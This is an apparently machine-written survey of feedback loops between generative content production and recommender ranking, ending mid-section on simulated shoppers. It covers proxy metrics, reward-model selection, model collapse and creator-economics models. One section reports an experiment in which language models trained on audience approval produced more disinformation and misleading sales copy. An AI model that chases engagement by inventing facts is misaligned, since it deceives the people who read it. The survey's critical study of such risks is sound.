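# Feedback Loops Between Automated Production and Automated Distribution in Media

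## How production and distribution algorithms form a loop

Media companies use production algorithms to choose which items to make, such as articles, songs, videos or advertisements, to produce those items, or to do both. Distribution algorithms, such as those behind social feeds, search engines and ad delivery systems, determine which people see which items. Production and distribution form a feedback loop when data on what people clicked, watched and skipped steers the next round of production, and the new items go out through the same distribution system.

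In an invented example, a video app's logs show that viewers in their twenties watched last week's clips about repotting houseplants almost to the end. A program reads the logs, finds few such clips for cactus owners, and writes a brief for a forty-second cactus clip that opens with a common mistake. This is automated commissioning, in which software uses audience data to choose the topic, format or brief of a new item, whether a person or a machine then makes it. A generative model, a program trained on many existing examples to produce new text, images or video, writes the script and renders the clip. The app's ranker estimates how each viewer would react, compares the clip with several hundred others that could fill the same slot, and shows it to a few thousand people. Some watch to the end, some swipe away after two seconds, and eleven complain that the advice is wrong. The app logs these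 responses, and the program uses them to write the next brief. If no person approves any step, the cycle is a closed loop.

The streaming company Netflix shows how much data the collecting step can take in. *Building on a House of Cards* (Tryon, 2015) cites a 2012 count of more than 30 million plays a day, along with every pause and rewind, 4 million ratings and 3 million searches. In a 2012 interview quoted in *Algorithmic Audiences, Serialized Streamers, and the Discontents of Datafication* (Gilbert), the Netflix executive Ted Sarandos said, "I know at what point you have turned it off." By 2017, Netflix was logging 100 billion events a day from more than 90 million members, or roughly 1,100 per member, according to *Data Science + Content* by Holloway (2017), its director of content science. The 2012 and 2017 counts may not define an event in the same way.

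### How a score steers what people see and what gets made

A ranker is a prediction program. Engineers train it on records of past showings, each describing the viewer, the item and what the viewer did. Over an enormous number of showings, the program predicts the viewer's reaction, compares the prediction with the record and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It can then estimate how likely a viewer is to click, like or fully watch an item they have never been shown. Punziano, Padricelli and Vettori (2025), in *Algorithmic Feedback Loops in Soft Science Disciplines*, list viewing times, comments, shares and likes as the signals behind the For You page, the main screen of the video app TikTok. They say YouTube's suggestions are based mainly on co-viewing, meaning that the site suggests videos other people watched after the current one.

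The ranker then has to turn several predictions into one order. A common method multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

Suppose a like counts 1 and a share counts 5. Clip A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a share, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Clip B has a 16% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.16 + 0.025 = 0.185, and A ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a share to 2, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.17, so B ranks above A. Neither clip has changed, but a producer or program that studies the results will now make more clips like B.

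Production also depends on how much these scores differ from person to person. The scores push every producer toward the same few hits if tastes mostly agree, but can support many niches if tastes vary. In *Media and Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2017 or later, the economist Matthew Gentzkow thought that people had overrated stable personal differences. In web-browsing data from 2008, liberals and conservatives both got more out of large news sites than small ones, and this shared preference far outweighed the political one. But those data predate the modern video feed, and Punziano and colleagues point out that For You pages differ even between users who are close to one another.

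Whatever their weights, the quantities in the formula are proxy metrics, which a company can measure and optimises in place of what it actually wants. The oldest online is click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown. Gentzkow explains that companies rely on proxies because machine learning works well where the decision is tightly specified, the objective is measurable and past cases are plentiful. Clicks and viewing time meet all these conditions at almost no cost, while whether an item left the viewer better informed meets hardly any of them. Tryon similarly points out that choosing to watch something on a streaming service is not the same as endorsing it, and that viewing data record what people watch far better than why.

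Proxies also go out of date. From 2006 to 2009, the Netflix Prize contest offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of Netflix's recommendations. Contestants worked on predicting members' ratings of films. Tryon notes that Netflix used very little of the winning algorithm, in part because it was moving from DVDs by post to streaming.

A generative model has no such target of its own. Left alone, it produces things that resemble its training examples. A score can steer it at several points. The lightest touch is to rewrite the brief, so that the model gets instructions that resemble past successes. A company can also have the model make fifty versions of a clip, run all fifty through a reward model (a model trained to predict how well an item will score) and publish only the best. The deepest intervention changes the generator itself. Engineers let it produce many items, score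 them, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring kinds of item become more likely. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so the quantity that training pushes up is

average predicted score − β × distance from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a large β the generator stays close to its original habits. With a small one it moves toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

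When a reward model is used to pick the best of fifty versions, the top version ranks first partly because it is good and partly because of error in the reward model's score. Searching five hundred versions gives more chances to pick one whose score is mostly error. A stronger search can therefore raise the predicted score while the audience's real reaction lags behind. In a loop, data on that reaction should correct the error, but whether it does depends on what the company measures. New data will correct a bad forecast of clicks fairly quickly, but will not correct the decision to aim for clicks.

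### Three forms of the loop

In the simplest arrangement, one firm makes or commissions items and also ranks them. *The Second Digital Disruption* describes how the streaming companies Netflix, Spotify, Amazon and MindGeek, an adult-video firm, use data to decide both what to promote and what to invest in. The best-known case is *House of Cards*, the political drama that Netflix launched in 2013. According to the press account that Tryon examines, Netflix had found a strong correlation between people who enjoyed the British original and fans of the actor Kevin Spacey and the director David Fincher, which helped shape a $100 million investment. Netflix then cut several trailers for different audiences. Spacey's fans saw a trailer featuring him, viewers of what the company classed as female-oriented content saw scenes between women, and art-cinema fans saw a trailer about Fincher, who had directed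 only two episodes of that season.

Gilbert describes a circular logic in which the interface guides viewers toward certain titles, the viewers select them, and those selections prompt the software to promote the same titles and others like them. Streaming services often steer viewers toward originals they own, so their commissioning teams cannot easily tell from the viewing figures how much of a hit's success came from audience interest and how much from promotion on the home page. The problem grows when a firm can also generate items cheaply, as Meta plans to do for its feeds.

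Loops also form across firms, even if nobody designed them. Platforms don't publish their exact formulas, but producers see which items do well and copy them. According to Punziano and colleagues, TikTok promotes videos that draw many views, likes and shares, and users respond by making similar ones. News publishers have been part of a similar loop for longer. *Automation at the heart of the industrialization of digital media* (Staii, 2017) reports survey figures from 2016 in which only 27% of French web users went straight to a news source; most arrived through search engines, social media, email or mobile alerts. Publishers therefore wrote to search engines' guidelines, tracked their audiences minute by minute with tools such as Chartbeat, and used social media to find topics and formats that were already popular. Some, including Buzzfeed and the French site Melty, readily admitted to managing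 their output this way, while others did it occasionally. Staii defines mechanization as equipping particular tasks with technology, and automation as linking the work of different companies. A newsroom in which people write every word can still be part of an automated system by this definition.

Using fifteen years of data on supply and demand on YouTube, *YouTube Apparatus* finds that some types of producer respond more to audience feedback than others, and that this difference shapes the ideological mix of what people watch. It treats political radicalisation on the site as a result of accelerated feedback in which creators and audiences radicalise each other. On that view, the ranking algorithm is not the only driver, because creators see views, likes and comments directly.

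The third form works more slowly, through training data. Generative models learn from published material. Once that material includes machine-made content, meaning text, images, audio or video that comes mainly from a generative model, new models train partly on the output of earlier ones. If a feed has favoured one style, that style will also be more common in the material that developers collect. Rankers have a similar problem because their training records cover only the items they showed. If a ranker wrongly scores an item low, the item attracts no viewers and the records contain no evidence of the mistake. Engineers can counter this by showing some items at random, though this slightly reduces engagement each time. Unlike the other two forms, this one can occur without any producer chasing a metric, because developers collect data that earlier systems have already shaped.

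### Degrees of human review

The degree of human supervision in these loops varies, although people often call them all "unsupervised". Human review here means review by someone who can stop or change an item, a brief or a setting, before or after it reaches the public. This excludes someone who only watches a dashboard. In the strictest arrangement, a reviewer approves every item. In looser ones, staff check only a sample or the items that draw complaints, and some systems have no review at all.

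Review methods differ greatly in how much staff time they take. Suppose a system publishes 10,000 clips a day and each takes one minute to check. Reviewing everything takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing a random 1% takes one person less than two hours. That sample will almost certainly expose a fault that affects one clip in twenty (the chance of missing it is about 0.6%), but any single dangerous clip has a 99% chance of getting past. Review after complaints takes the least time but depends on viewers who can recognise the fault. The eleven people who knew about cacti complained, but everyone else may have followed the advice.

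A loop can be automatic at some steps and manual at others. In *Automating the News*, Diakopoulos (2019) expects that "most workflows will not be entirely automated" and that the level of automation will vary by stage. For *House of Cards*, for example, software logged the viewing and recommended the finished series, but people did everything in between. Tryon, following the media scholar Timothy Havens, adds that Netflix bought the rights to an existing property and that its programmers interpreted the data before they decided. The popular story that an algorithm commissioned the series is therefore exaggerated.

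Reviewing one step of the loop does not give a person oversight of the other steps. For example, suppose an editor must approve every clip but receives only clips made to a program's briefs. The editor can reject a bad clip but never sees the subjects the program left out, and so may approve thousands of acceptable clips without noticing that they all cover the same subject.

### Where the idea came from

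Media scholars first treated algorithms mostly as a way of sorting culture. Ted Striphas gave the name "algorithmic culture" to the way people hand the work of culture over to computation. His 2015 definition, as quoted by Gilbert, describes this work as "the sorting, classifying, and hierarchizing of people, places, objects, and ideas", and does not mention production. Hallinan and Striphas, in *Recommended for you*, similarly interpret the Netflix Prize as both an engineering contest and an effort to reinterpret what culture means.

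Scholars began discussing algorithms in media production at about the same time. In *Automated media*, Philip Napoli (2014) examined algorithms in both media production and consumption using institutional theory, which studies how rules and norms shape what organisations do. Havens complained in *Media Programming in an Era of Big Data* (2014) that very little writing on algorithmic culture examined the algorithms themselves or their effect on production practices.

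Automated production involves two jobs, predicting demand and creating content, but in the early 2010s one system seldom did both. Demand Media, a web publisher that Poynter (2009) had profiled, used algorithms to predict what a piece would earn before anyone produced it. On 17 March 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* posted a short report of a magnitude 4.4 earthquake within minutes. Gentzkow recounts that an algorithm wrote the entire report, which was prompted by the earthquake rather than a forecast of clicks. A closed loop needs both jobs, with the system using the forecast to decide what content to generate.

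Gentzkow expected AI to affect media more through matching items to people than through producing them. Automated production, he wrote, was "likely to be a minor part of this story for the foreseeable future", because most of the value in media lies in judgment, interpretation and creativity, where he expected humans to lead for many years. This was reasonable given the software of the time. Staii reports a vendor's figure of about 1.5 billion automated news briefs a year, but they were mainly descriptive pieces such as sports results and stock quotes. At the three news outlets Lindén studied in *Algorithms for journalism*, automation had likewise taken over monotonous routine tasks, with gains in efficiency and some job losses.

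Generative models now write essays and scripts, compose songs and render video on request, which is the complex work that Gentzkow predicted would stay with people. His account of where machine learning succeeds has held up better, and it now applies to production too. Once a ranker's data can be used to grade generated items, making them also becomes a tightly specified problem with a measurable objective and many past cases.

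### Three expectations

One expectation is that over time such a loop moves further from what people value, because each round selects for the proxy and widens the gap between it and the real goal. Variety may also shrink, an effect known as homogenisation. New America's *Why Am I Seeing This?* raises this possibility. Recommenders influence which items get made, so production that follows popularity signals could narrow users' choices. Gentzkow feared a worse outcome, in which algorithms become ever more expert at catering to tastes for misleading or trivial material. If this expectation is right, measured engagement should hold up or rise while independent measures, such as what people say they are glad to have seen, get worse.

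Others would expect audiences and platforms to correct the drift. People get bored, complain, cancel or ask a friend instead. In a Nielsen report on late 2018 that Gilbert cites, streaming viewers mostly found things to watch through familiar programmes and personal recommendations, and algorithmic recommendations came sixth. Platforms can also intervene, as Facebook did when it lowered the ranking of sites that its users said they trusted less. Much depends on how quickly these corrections happen. A viewer may click thousands of times before the company learns from a cancellation that something is wrong, and by then producers have made a great deal more of the same.

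The remaining, less dramatic expectation is that the loop mostly gives people more of what they want. Tryon sees continuity with older television, whose programmers also chose shows using whatever audience data they had. *The Second Digital Disruption* argues that data make creative production far less risky, which should mean fewer expensive failures. Even if this expectation proves right, Gentzkow's worry could still hold, because what people want from media can differ from what serves the public. The answer may also vary by setting. An advertiser who counts sales is measuring something close to the real goal, while a feed that counts seconds watched may be measuring something far from it.

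## What mathematical models predict

In an invented example, a video app starts with equal amounts of two styles of clip, A and B. Viewers click on A 11% of the time and on B 10% of the time. Producers copy whatever drew clicks, so each style's share of the next round's output equals its share of this round's clicks. The ratio of A's output to B's is therefore multiplied by 11/10, or 1.1, each round. After ten rounds it reaches 1.1^10, about 2.6 to 1, and A makes up 72% of output.

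If the ranker also shows each clip in proportion to its style's click rate, a clip in style A gets 1.1 times the showings and 1.1 times the clicks per showing. Producers and ranker both amplify the same small preference, and their effects multiply, so the odds in favor of A grow by a factor of 1.21 each round. A reaches 87% of output after ten rounds and passes 99% after 25, compared with 49 rounds when only the producers respond.

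Nothing in either version slows A down. Real viewers, though, may tire of a style they see constantly. Write a for A's share of output, and let the click rates be

A: 0.11 × (1 − 0.5a)
B: 0.10 × (1 − 0.5(1 − a))

At equal shares, A still has its 10% lead. The lead shrinks as A spreads and disappears when A makes up about 57% of output, so A's share settles there. Adding the ranker gets the system to that point sooner but does not change the share, because the ratio of the two rates there is 1, and 1 multiplied by itself is still 1.

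Boredom is one form of damping, which weakens a style's advantage as the style spreads. If the strength of boredom, the 0.5 in both formulas, drops to 0.1, A settles at a 95% share. Below about 0.09, A keeps its advantage at every share and takes over completely.

Clips from outside the loop also have a damping effect. Suppose viewers never tire, but 20% of each round's clips come from people who ignore the figures and split their work evenly between the styles. With the ranker left out again, A's share settles at 59%. If those people make 5% of the clips, it settles at 79%, and if they make 1%, at 95%. The same 10% difference in click rate can therefore leave A with a modest majority or nearly all of the clips, depending on the amount of damping.

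### Retraining on what the audience picks

The same arithmetic applies when a company retrains a generator on its users' favourites. Image services such as Midjourney offer four pictures for a prompt, and the user enlarges one. The chosen pictures end up in public data sets, and developers train later models on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled this cycle. In each round the generator offers K candidates, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r (the reward) measures how much users like it. When K is large, retraining on the picks gives

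new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) ÷ average of e^r

If e^r is 1.1 times as large for A as for B, this is the two-style example with producers alone.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises every round until it reaches the highest level available at the start, while its variance falls to zero. Each round's guaranteed gain is proportional to the remaining variance, so it shrinks toward zero as the loop continues. They also found that, with large K, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same generator as training once against a reward model with drift penalty β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1 and a hundred to β = 0.01. A company that keeps repeating the cycle can therefore end up with the equivalent of a very weak drift penalty, even though no engineer chose it.

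This proof assumes fixed tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let exposure change tastes. After each round, users' preferences move part of the way toward the average of what the generator now makes, so seeing more of a style makes people like it more. If the company retrains only on users' picks, almost any item can be the final winner. An item that starts with a large enough lead in both output and tastes takes over permanently, which they call "winner lock-in". The winner need not be what users would have liked best at the start.

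Mixing in enough reference data, meaning material from a fixed outside source, removes the lock-in, and the system then settles at the same point wherever it starts. The proof relies on a bound on how much one round of picking can magnify a difference between two starting points. That bound is always above 6, so a guarantee based on it alone would require more than five-sixths of the training data to come from outside. Much less may be enough in practice. In the two-style example, where tastes are fixed, 1% was enough to prevent a complete takeover, but not a lopsided result.

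The predictions therefore depend on whether exposure makes people like content more or grow bored with it, which mathematics cannot settle. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions. These studies are reasonable evidence that opinions drift, but weaker evidence that people who have watched many clips on one subject want more of them.

Rankers can produce a similar runaway loop without any generator. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) modelled how a user's interests respond to recommendations, and found that a perfectly accurate ranker often pushes them to extremes quickly. The best remedies it found were to keep showing some items at random and to let the pool of candidate items grow at least linearly. Generators can easily enlarge the pool, but the analysis assumes that items are independent of users. That assumption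 fails for clips that copy last week's most popular clips, so ten thousand near-copies may add almost nothing to the effective pool.

### Model collapse

Retraining can also damage a generator when no audience is involved. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that builds up when developers train successive generators on earlier generators' output. Suppose a style makes up 1% of a generator's output and the next generator trains on 100 samples of that output. There is a 37% chance that none of the samples will have that style, and a generator that has never seen a style is unlikely to produce it. Common styles are much less likely to be lost this way than rare ones.

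The theory is firmest for the extreme case in which each generation trains only on the output of the last. For data that follow a bell curve, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower bound on the expected distance between the original data and the generator after T generations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

distance ≥ 1 − exp(−T² × d ÷ (128π × n))

Here d is the effective number of dimensions in the data and n is the sample size. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.002 after 10 generations, 0.22 after 100, and 0.63 after 200. Larger samples delay the damage but don't prevent it. Keeping some real data helps more, and according to the same work, even 1% changes the outcome qualitatively.

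*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a much less encouraging result, a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the finding that real data can keep errors from growing without limit.

Collapse has been proved to occur when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but developers can avoid it if they keep adding real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) takes this position, while warning that the share of real data must stay high enough, with the threshold depending on the model. Ferbach and colleagues extended an earlier stability proof, which covered training data that was up to one-third synthetic, to any fraction, provided that the best model the developers could train is close enough to the real data and training starts near that model.

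The assumption that new data fully replaces old data describes the media as a whole poorly, because books, films and old web pages remain when new clips arrive. It better describes a company that retrains its generator every week only on the previous week's hits. Sampling error and audience selection would together narrow that company's output.

### When crowding lowers earnings

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, adds money. Creators on a platform choose between making an item by hand and generating it, and an item earns less when it has more rivals. The model has these parts:

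- p is the distribution of audience tastes. Creators' own tastes follow the same distribution.
- g is the distribution of what the generator makes.
- q is the distribution of what ends up on the platform.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly engagement responds to the number of viewers as opposed to the number of items.
- c is the cost of making an item by hand. Generation is free.
- γ is the platform's commission.

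Viewers engage only with items close to their taste. In a genre with audience p and content q, the number of likes is p^α × q^(1−α). Extra items bring extra likes, but fewer each time, since viewers have limited attention. Dividing the likes equally among the items gives (p/q)^α each, so after commission a creator earns

(1 − γ) × (p/q)^α

Each creator makes at most one item. Making it by hand lowers her payoff by c but lets her match her own taste, while using the generator leaves her payoff unreduced but gives her a random draw from g. Total engagement is the sum of p^α × q^(1−α) over all genres, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when content matches taste (q = p).

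Suppose two genres have equal audiences, p = (0.5, 0.5), and a generator favours the first, g = (0.8, 0.2), with α = 0.5, c = 0.7 and γ = 0. Before the generator arrives, every creator works by hand, earns 1 and keeps 0.30 after costs, and content matches taste. If everyone then uses the generator, q = g. An item in the crowded genre earns √(0.5/0.8) = 0.79 and one in the neglected genre earns √(0.5/0.2) = 1.58, so a random draw from the generator earns 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 1.58 = 0.949 on average. A creator who went back to manual work in the neglected genre would keep 1.58 − 0.70 = 0.88, which is less than 0.949. So nobody goes back, and engagement falls from 1.000 to 0.949.

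If the cost of manual work, c, is below 1.581 − 0.949, or about 0.63, some creators who like the neglected genre move back to manual work until the two methods pay equally well.

| Case | Content in the two genres | Earnings per item | Creators working by hand | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generator, c = 0.7 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Generator, c = 0.7 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.79 / 1.58 | 0% | 0.949 |
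| Generator, c = 0.5 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.81 / 1.44 | 5% | 0.964 |
| Generator, c = 0.3 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 1.24 | 16% | 0.984 |

Crowding damps the feedback in this model enough to stop the first genre from taking over, but it cannot close the gap between genres, because a creator needs a premium in the neglected genre to cover the cost of manual work. Creators who adopt the generator have little reason to object, since at c = 0.7 their profit rises from 0.30 to 0.95. Viewers in the neglected genre are worse off, and so are creators in the crowded genre who cannot use the generator, whose profit drops from 0.30 to 0.09.

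The mismatch depends heavily on the assumption that creators cannot control what the generator produces. If they could choose the genre without effort, they would move to the one with a payoff of 1.58 until both genres had the same payoff and content matched taste. Chaimanowong defends the assumption by treating p as variation within a single prompt. For example, creators have already asked for a dog playing with a tennis ball, but the breed, posture and background remain open, and controlling those details takes effort. Automated commissioning is meant to reduce that effort. In this model, it would help viewers as long as the audience data reveal which tastes the platform is neglecting.

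### Paying for scarce work without an AI detector

Chaimanowong's remedy is a flat bonus, w, which the platform pays for every item whose ordinary revenue reaches an announced threshold, regardless of how the creator made the item. Items in the neglected genre earn more because they have fewer rivals, so the platform can set the threshold at a level that they reach and items in the crowded genre do not.

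The bonus then favours manual work even if the platform cannot tell which work is manual. In the example with c = 0.7, a creator who works by hand in the neglected genre always earns the bonus, while one who uses the generator lands in that genre only one time in five. Each unit of bonus therefore raises the expected payoff by 1 for manual work and by 0.2 for generated work. A bonus above about 0.084 would bring some creators back to manual work. However, the platform in that example takes no commission, so it would have no money to fund the bonus.

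No scheme of this kind can fully restore the match between content and taste unless the generator is perfect. If content matched taste exactly, every item would earn the same amount, and the threshold would reward either all of them or none. Creators working by hand would earn as much as those using the generator but would still have to pay c, so they would all switch to the generator, and content would follow g instead of taste. The platform can get as close to a match as it likes by lowering the threshold, but the bonuses then cost more, and some content remains machine-made.

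Whether the bonus pays for itself depends on how the generator splits its output between genres. Chaimanowong works through a two-genre case with an 85% commission and c = 0.15. A bonus of roughly 0.09 maximises the platform's profit if the split is 0.9 to 0.1 or 0.85 to 0.15, but with the 0.8 to 0.2 split used above, the platform does best by paying no bonus. For that split, Chaimanowong's formulas give a profit of 0.806 per viewer without a bonus and at most about 0.797 with one large enough to change anyone's behaviour. At the bonus that yields 0.797, nearly 70% of the payments miss their target and go to machine-made items that happened to land in the neglected genre.

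The commission matters even more. Chaimanowong cites typical rates of 30% to 45% for platforms such as Meta and YouTube, far below the 85% in the example. With a 45% commission, a 0.9 to 0.1 generator and c equal to the creators' remaining 55%, every bonus is a net loss for the platform under the same formulas, because the platform pays the full bonus but collects only its commission on the extra engagement. Chaimanowong also proves that, under certain conditions, a revenue threshold does as well as the best scheme a platform could run with an AI detector. One condition is a commission of at most two-thirds when α = 0.5, so the proof does not cover the worked examples that show a profit.

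The case for paying a bonus looks better over time. Chaimanowong simulated ten periods, training each new generator on the platform's content from the period before. Audience tastes formed two clusters, centred on −2 and +2. Without a bonus, most of the content drifted close to 0, which matched almost nobody's taste, and platform revenue fell to 0.705 out of a possible 0.9. The best bonus tested kept revenue at 0.876 and raised total profit over the ten periods by about 8%, from 7.60 to 8.19. A more generous bonus kept revenue at 0.891, but cost so much that profit in the final period was lower than under the best bonus. These runs used a 90% commission, so they are stronger evidence that bonuses can slow a collapse than that a real platform would choose to pay them.

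### Contests between creators and generators

Other economists have modelled generators as rivals that depend on the people they compete with. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a Tullock contest, in which each contestant receives traffic in proportion to its output. If people produce s in total, the generator produces k × s^b, where k measures how efficiently it uses their work and b lies between 0 and 1. If k = 1 and b = 1, the generator always matches total human output and takes half the traffic. Its share can't grow when people produce less, because its own output falls by the same amount.

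Because of this dependence, the generator's strength changes the bounds on total human output in a large market by only a constant factor, which Yao and colleagues interpret as symbiosis. That term is generous, since human output and earnings both fell in their simulations as the generator improved, and they accept that some individuals may do much worse than the total suggests.

When every creator can use the generator for free, the model with a single topic has a stable outcome in which the creators with the highest costs switch to the generator. If the number of creators grows fast enough relative to traffic, almost all of them switch. The few who don't are very efficient and can earn more than before. With several topics, there may be no stable outcome. Yao and colleagues construct an example with two creators. When the first switches to the generator, the second faces stiffer competition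 and produces less. The generator then has less human work to draw on, so the first creator stops using it. The second then adopts it, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

In simulations by Yao and colleagues, human creators moved from popular topics to niche ones once the generator became strong enough. This agrees with Chaimanowong's two-genre example, in which manual work survives only in the neglected genre. The two models differ in what makes the generator strong. Yao and colleagues assume that it trains only on human work, so it weakens when people retreat, which draws them back. If it could also train on machine-made content, this effect would be weaker, and the model would include a risk of collapse. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) models a contest over time between one person and a cheaper generator, and also treats human work as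 the only source of improvement. Neither this model nor Yao's lets the generator choose topics from audience data.

Creators might try to protect themselves by withholding their work from the generator. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, give them that option. The platform owns the generator and returns a fraction ρ of the revenue it brings in to creators who share their work, in proportion to what each contributes. A creator gains by sharing when ρ exceeds

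own quality ÷ (total human quality + k × quality shared by others)

where k again measures the generator's efficiency. Suppose there are ten equal creators, k = 1 and ρ = 0.11. If nobody shares, each gets a tenth of the traffic's value, 0.100. The first to share gets 0.101, a small gain. That makes sharing more attractive to the rest, and once all ten share, each gets only 0.056, because the generator now takes half the traffic and returns 11% of its revenue. Anyone who pulled out alone would fall further, to 0.053. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each creator's best move leaves all of them worse off.

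Consent alone would therefore give creators little protection on a large platform. The more creators there are, the smaller the payment needed to get them all to share, although a creator who accounts for much of the total quality has more reason to hold out. The platform may still pay more than the minimum out of self-interest. People produce more when ρ is higher, and in the simulations platforms with powerful generators earned the most when they shared revenue generously. That result depends on the main model's assumption that human work is what attracts viewers. The model is also a one-shot game, so clicks cannot influence later rounds.

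The ranker's rule for dividing attention can make production unstable. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators who use AI tools that draw on other creators' work, so one person's effort improves everyone's output. Creators may then prefer to rely on others' effort instead of making their own. The paper shows that two familiar rules, giving all attention to the best item and dividing it in proportion to quality, can each leave creators with no stable outcome.

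Their alternative caps the attention each creator can receive at a fixed share. A creator with a 10% share and a quality score of 0.8 gets 8% of the attention. The remaining 2% goes to filler, which could be machine-made, rather than to rivals. Since nobody can win attention by outdoing a competitor, one creator's effort can only help the others. Ohayon and colleagues prove that this rule always has a stable outcome that every creator likes at least as well as any other stable outcome. Finding the best shares is computationally hard in general, though good approximations exist for some cases. The rule also needs a quality score that the platform can measure, and predicted engagement is one they suggest.

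None of these models separates what a platform optimises from what viewers value. Ferbach's reward and Chaimanowong's likes, for example, count as the benefit itself. In *Pandora Box or Golden Fleece*, Gao, Wang and Huang (2025) do separate quality from creativity, and find that AI tools can raise the first while lowering the second, but that is a different problem from a platform optimising a poor proxy. If viewers clicked on style A only because its headlines were misleading, A would still reach 72% in ten rounds. The models can therefore show when a loop narrows what people see, but not whether it moves away from what they value.

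## Simulations and laboratory experiments

An audience can reward something that is bad for it. A mathematical model that counts likes as the benefit cannot show this, but an experiment can if researchers measure approval and accuracy separately. El and Zou (2025) measured both in *Moloch's Bargain*, using two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each has about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and anyone can download and retrain them.

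### Training on a simulated audience

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. Each task used 1,024 sources, and the model wrote two versions for each source. Twenty simulated people compared the two versions, wrote down their thoughts and each picked one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, working from short character sketches. One sketch plainly describes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so the group was not a realistic sample of shoppers or voters.

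El and Zou then fine-tuned each model in two ways. The first method trained it on the version that most of the audience had picked and the reasoning the model had written before producing it. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts. After one round of training, they compared each model's output with that of its original version on 1,024 new sources. With text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the comparisons and Llama's won 52.4%. In sales, Llama won 55.9% and Qwen won 50.5%.

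A larger model, GPT-4o, checked all the texts for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Job and type of content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
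| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The best-known figure from the study, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, refers to Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of social media posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell from about 80 posts to 57, even though its posts also became more popular. The study counted a post as disinformation only if GPT-4o found a number in it that was missing from the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This test would miss a false claim with no number in it and could flag a harmless phrase such as "three things to know".

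Some of the other headline figures are weaker than they look. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% means that Llama's pitches won 56.3% of their contests after the plain training, with no actual purchases involved. The 14.0% comes from training with text feedback and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches for deception three times, and in two of those runs it flagged 26 before training and 26 after. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

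El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19% and 18% relative to the untrained models. Llama's sales result was much clearer this time, with misrepresentation up from 2.44% to 3.58% under text feedback. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence is therefore strongest for populist language and misrepresentation in sales. Even for these results, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning itself, because the study had no control model fine-tuned on versions picked at random.

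The study did test one result on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared sales texts for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated 55.9%. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. Participants saw only the two texts, so they could say which one made them more likely to buy, but not whether it described the product correctly.

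This experiment covered one link of the loop, from audience choices to a generator. It had no ranker, so popular posts reached no more people than unpopular ones. It also had no second round in which readers might learn to distrust the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to penalise invented facts. Training on real clicks, as some advertising experiments do, would allow that kind of correction.

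### Recommenders that retrain on their own results

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated the distribution side over 15 cycles. In each cycle, a recommender showed every simulated shopper five products, the shopper picked one, and the recommender retrained on the picks. The shoppers, about 4,900 for office products and 19,400 for toys and games, were language-model agents with profiles built from real Amazon purchase histories. Each agent kept its last five picks in memory and revised its profile every five cycles.

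The study compared two kinds of recommender. Traditional ones (SASRec and Mamba4Rec) give every product its own identifier and score the products against the shopper's history. Generative ones (TIGER and OneRec) describe each product with a short sequence of codes, ordered from coarse to fine, and predict the sequence one code at a time. "Generative" here means generating codes for existing products, not creating new products. The catalogue stayed fixed throughout.

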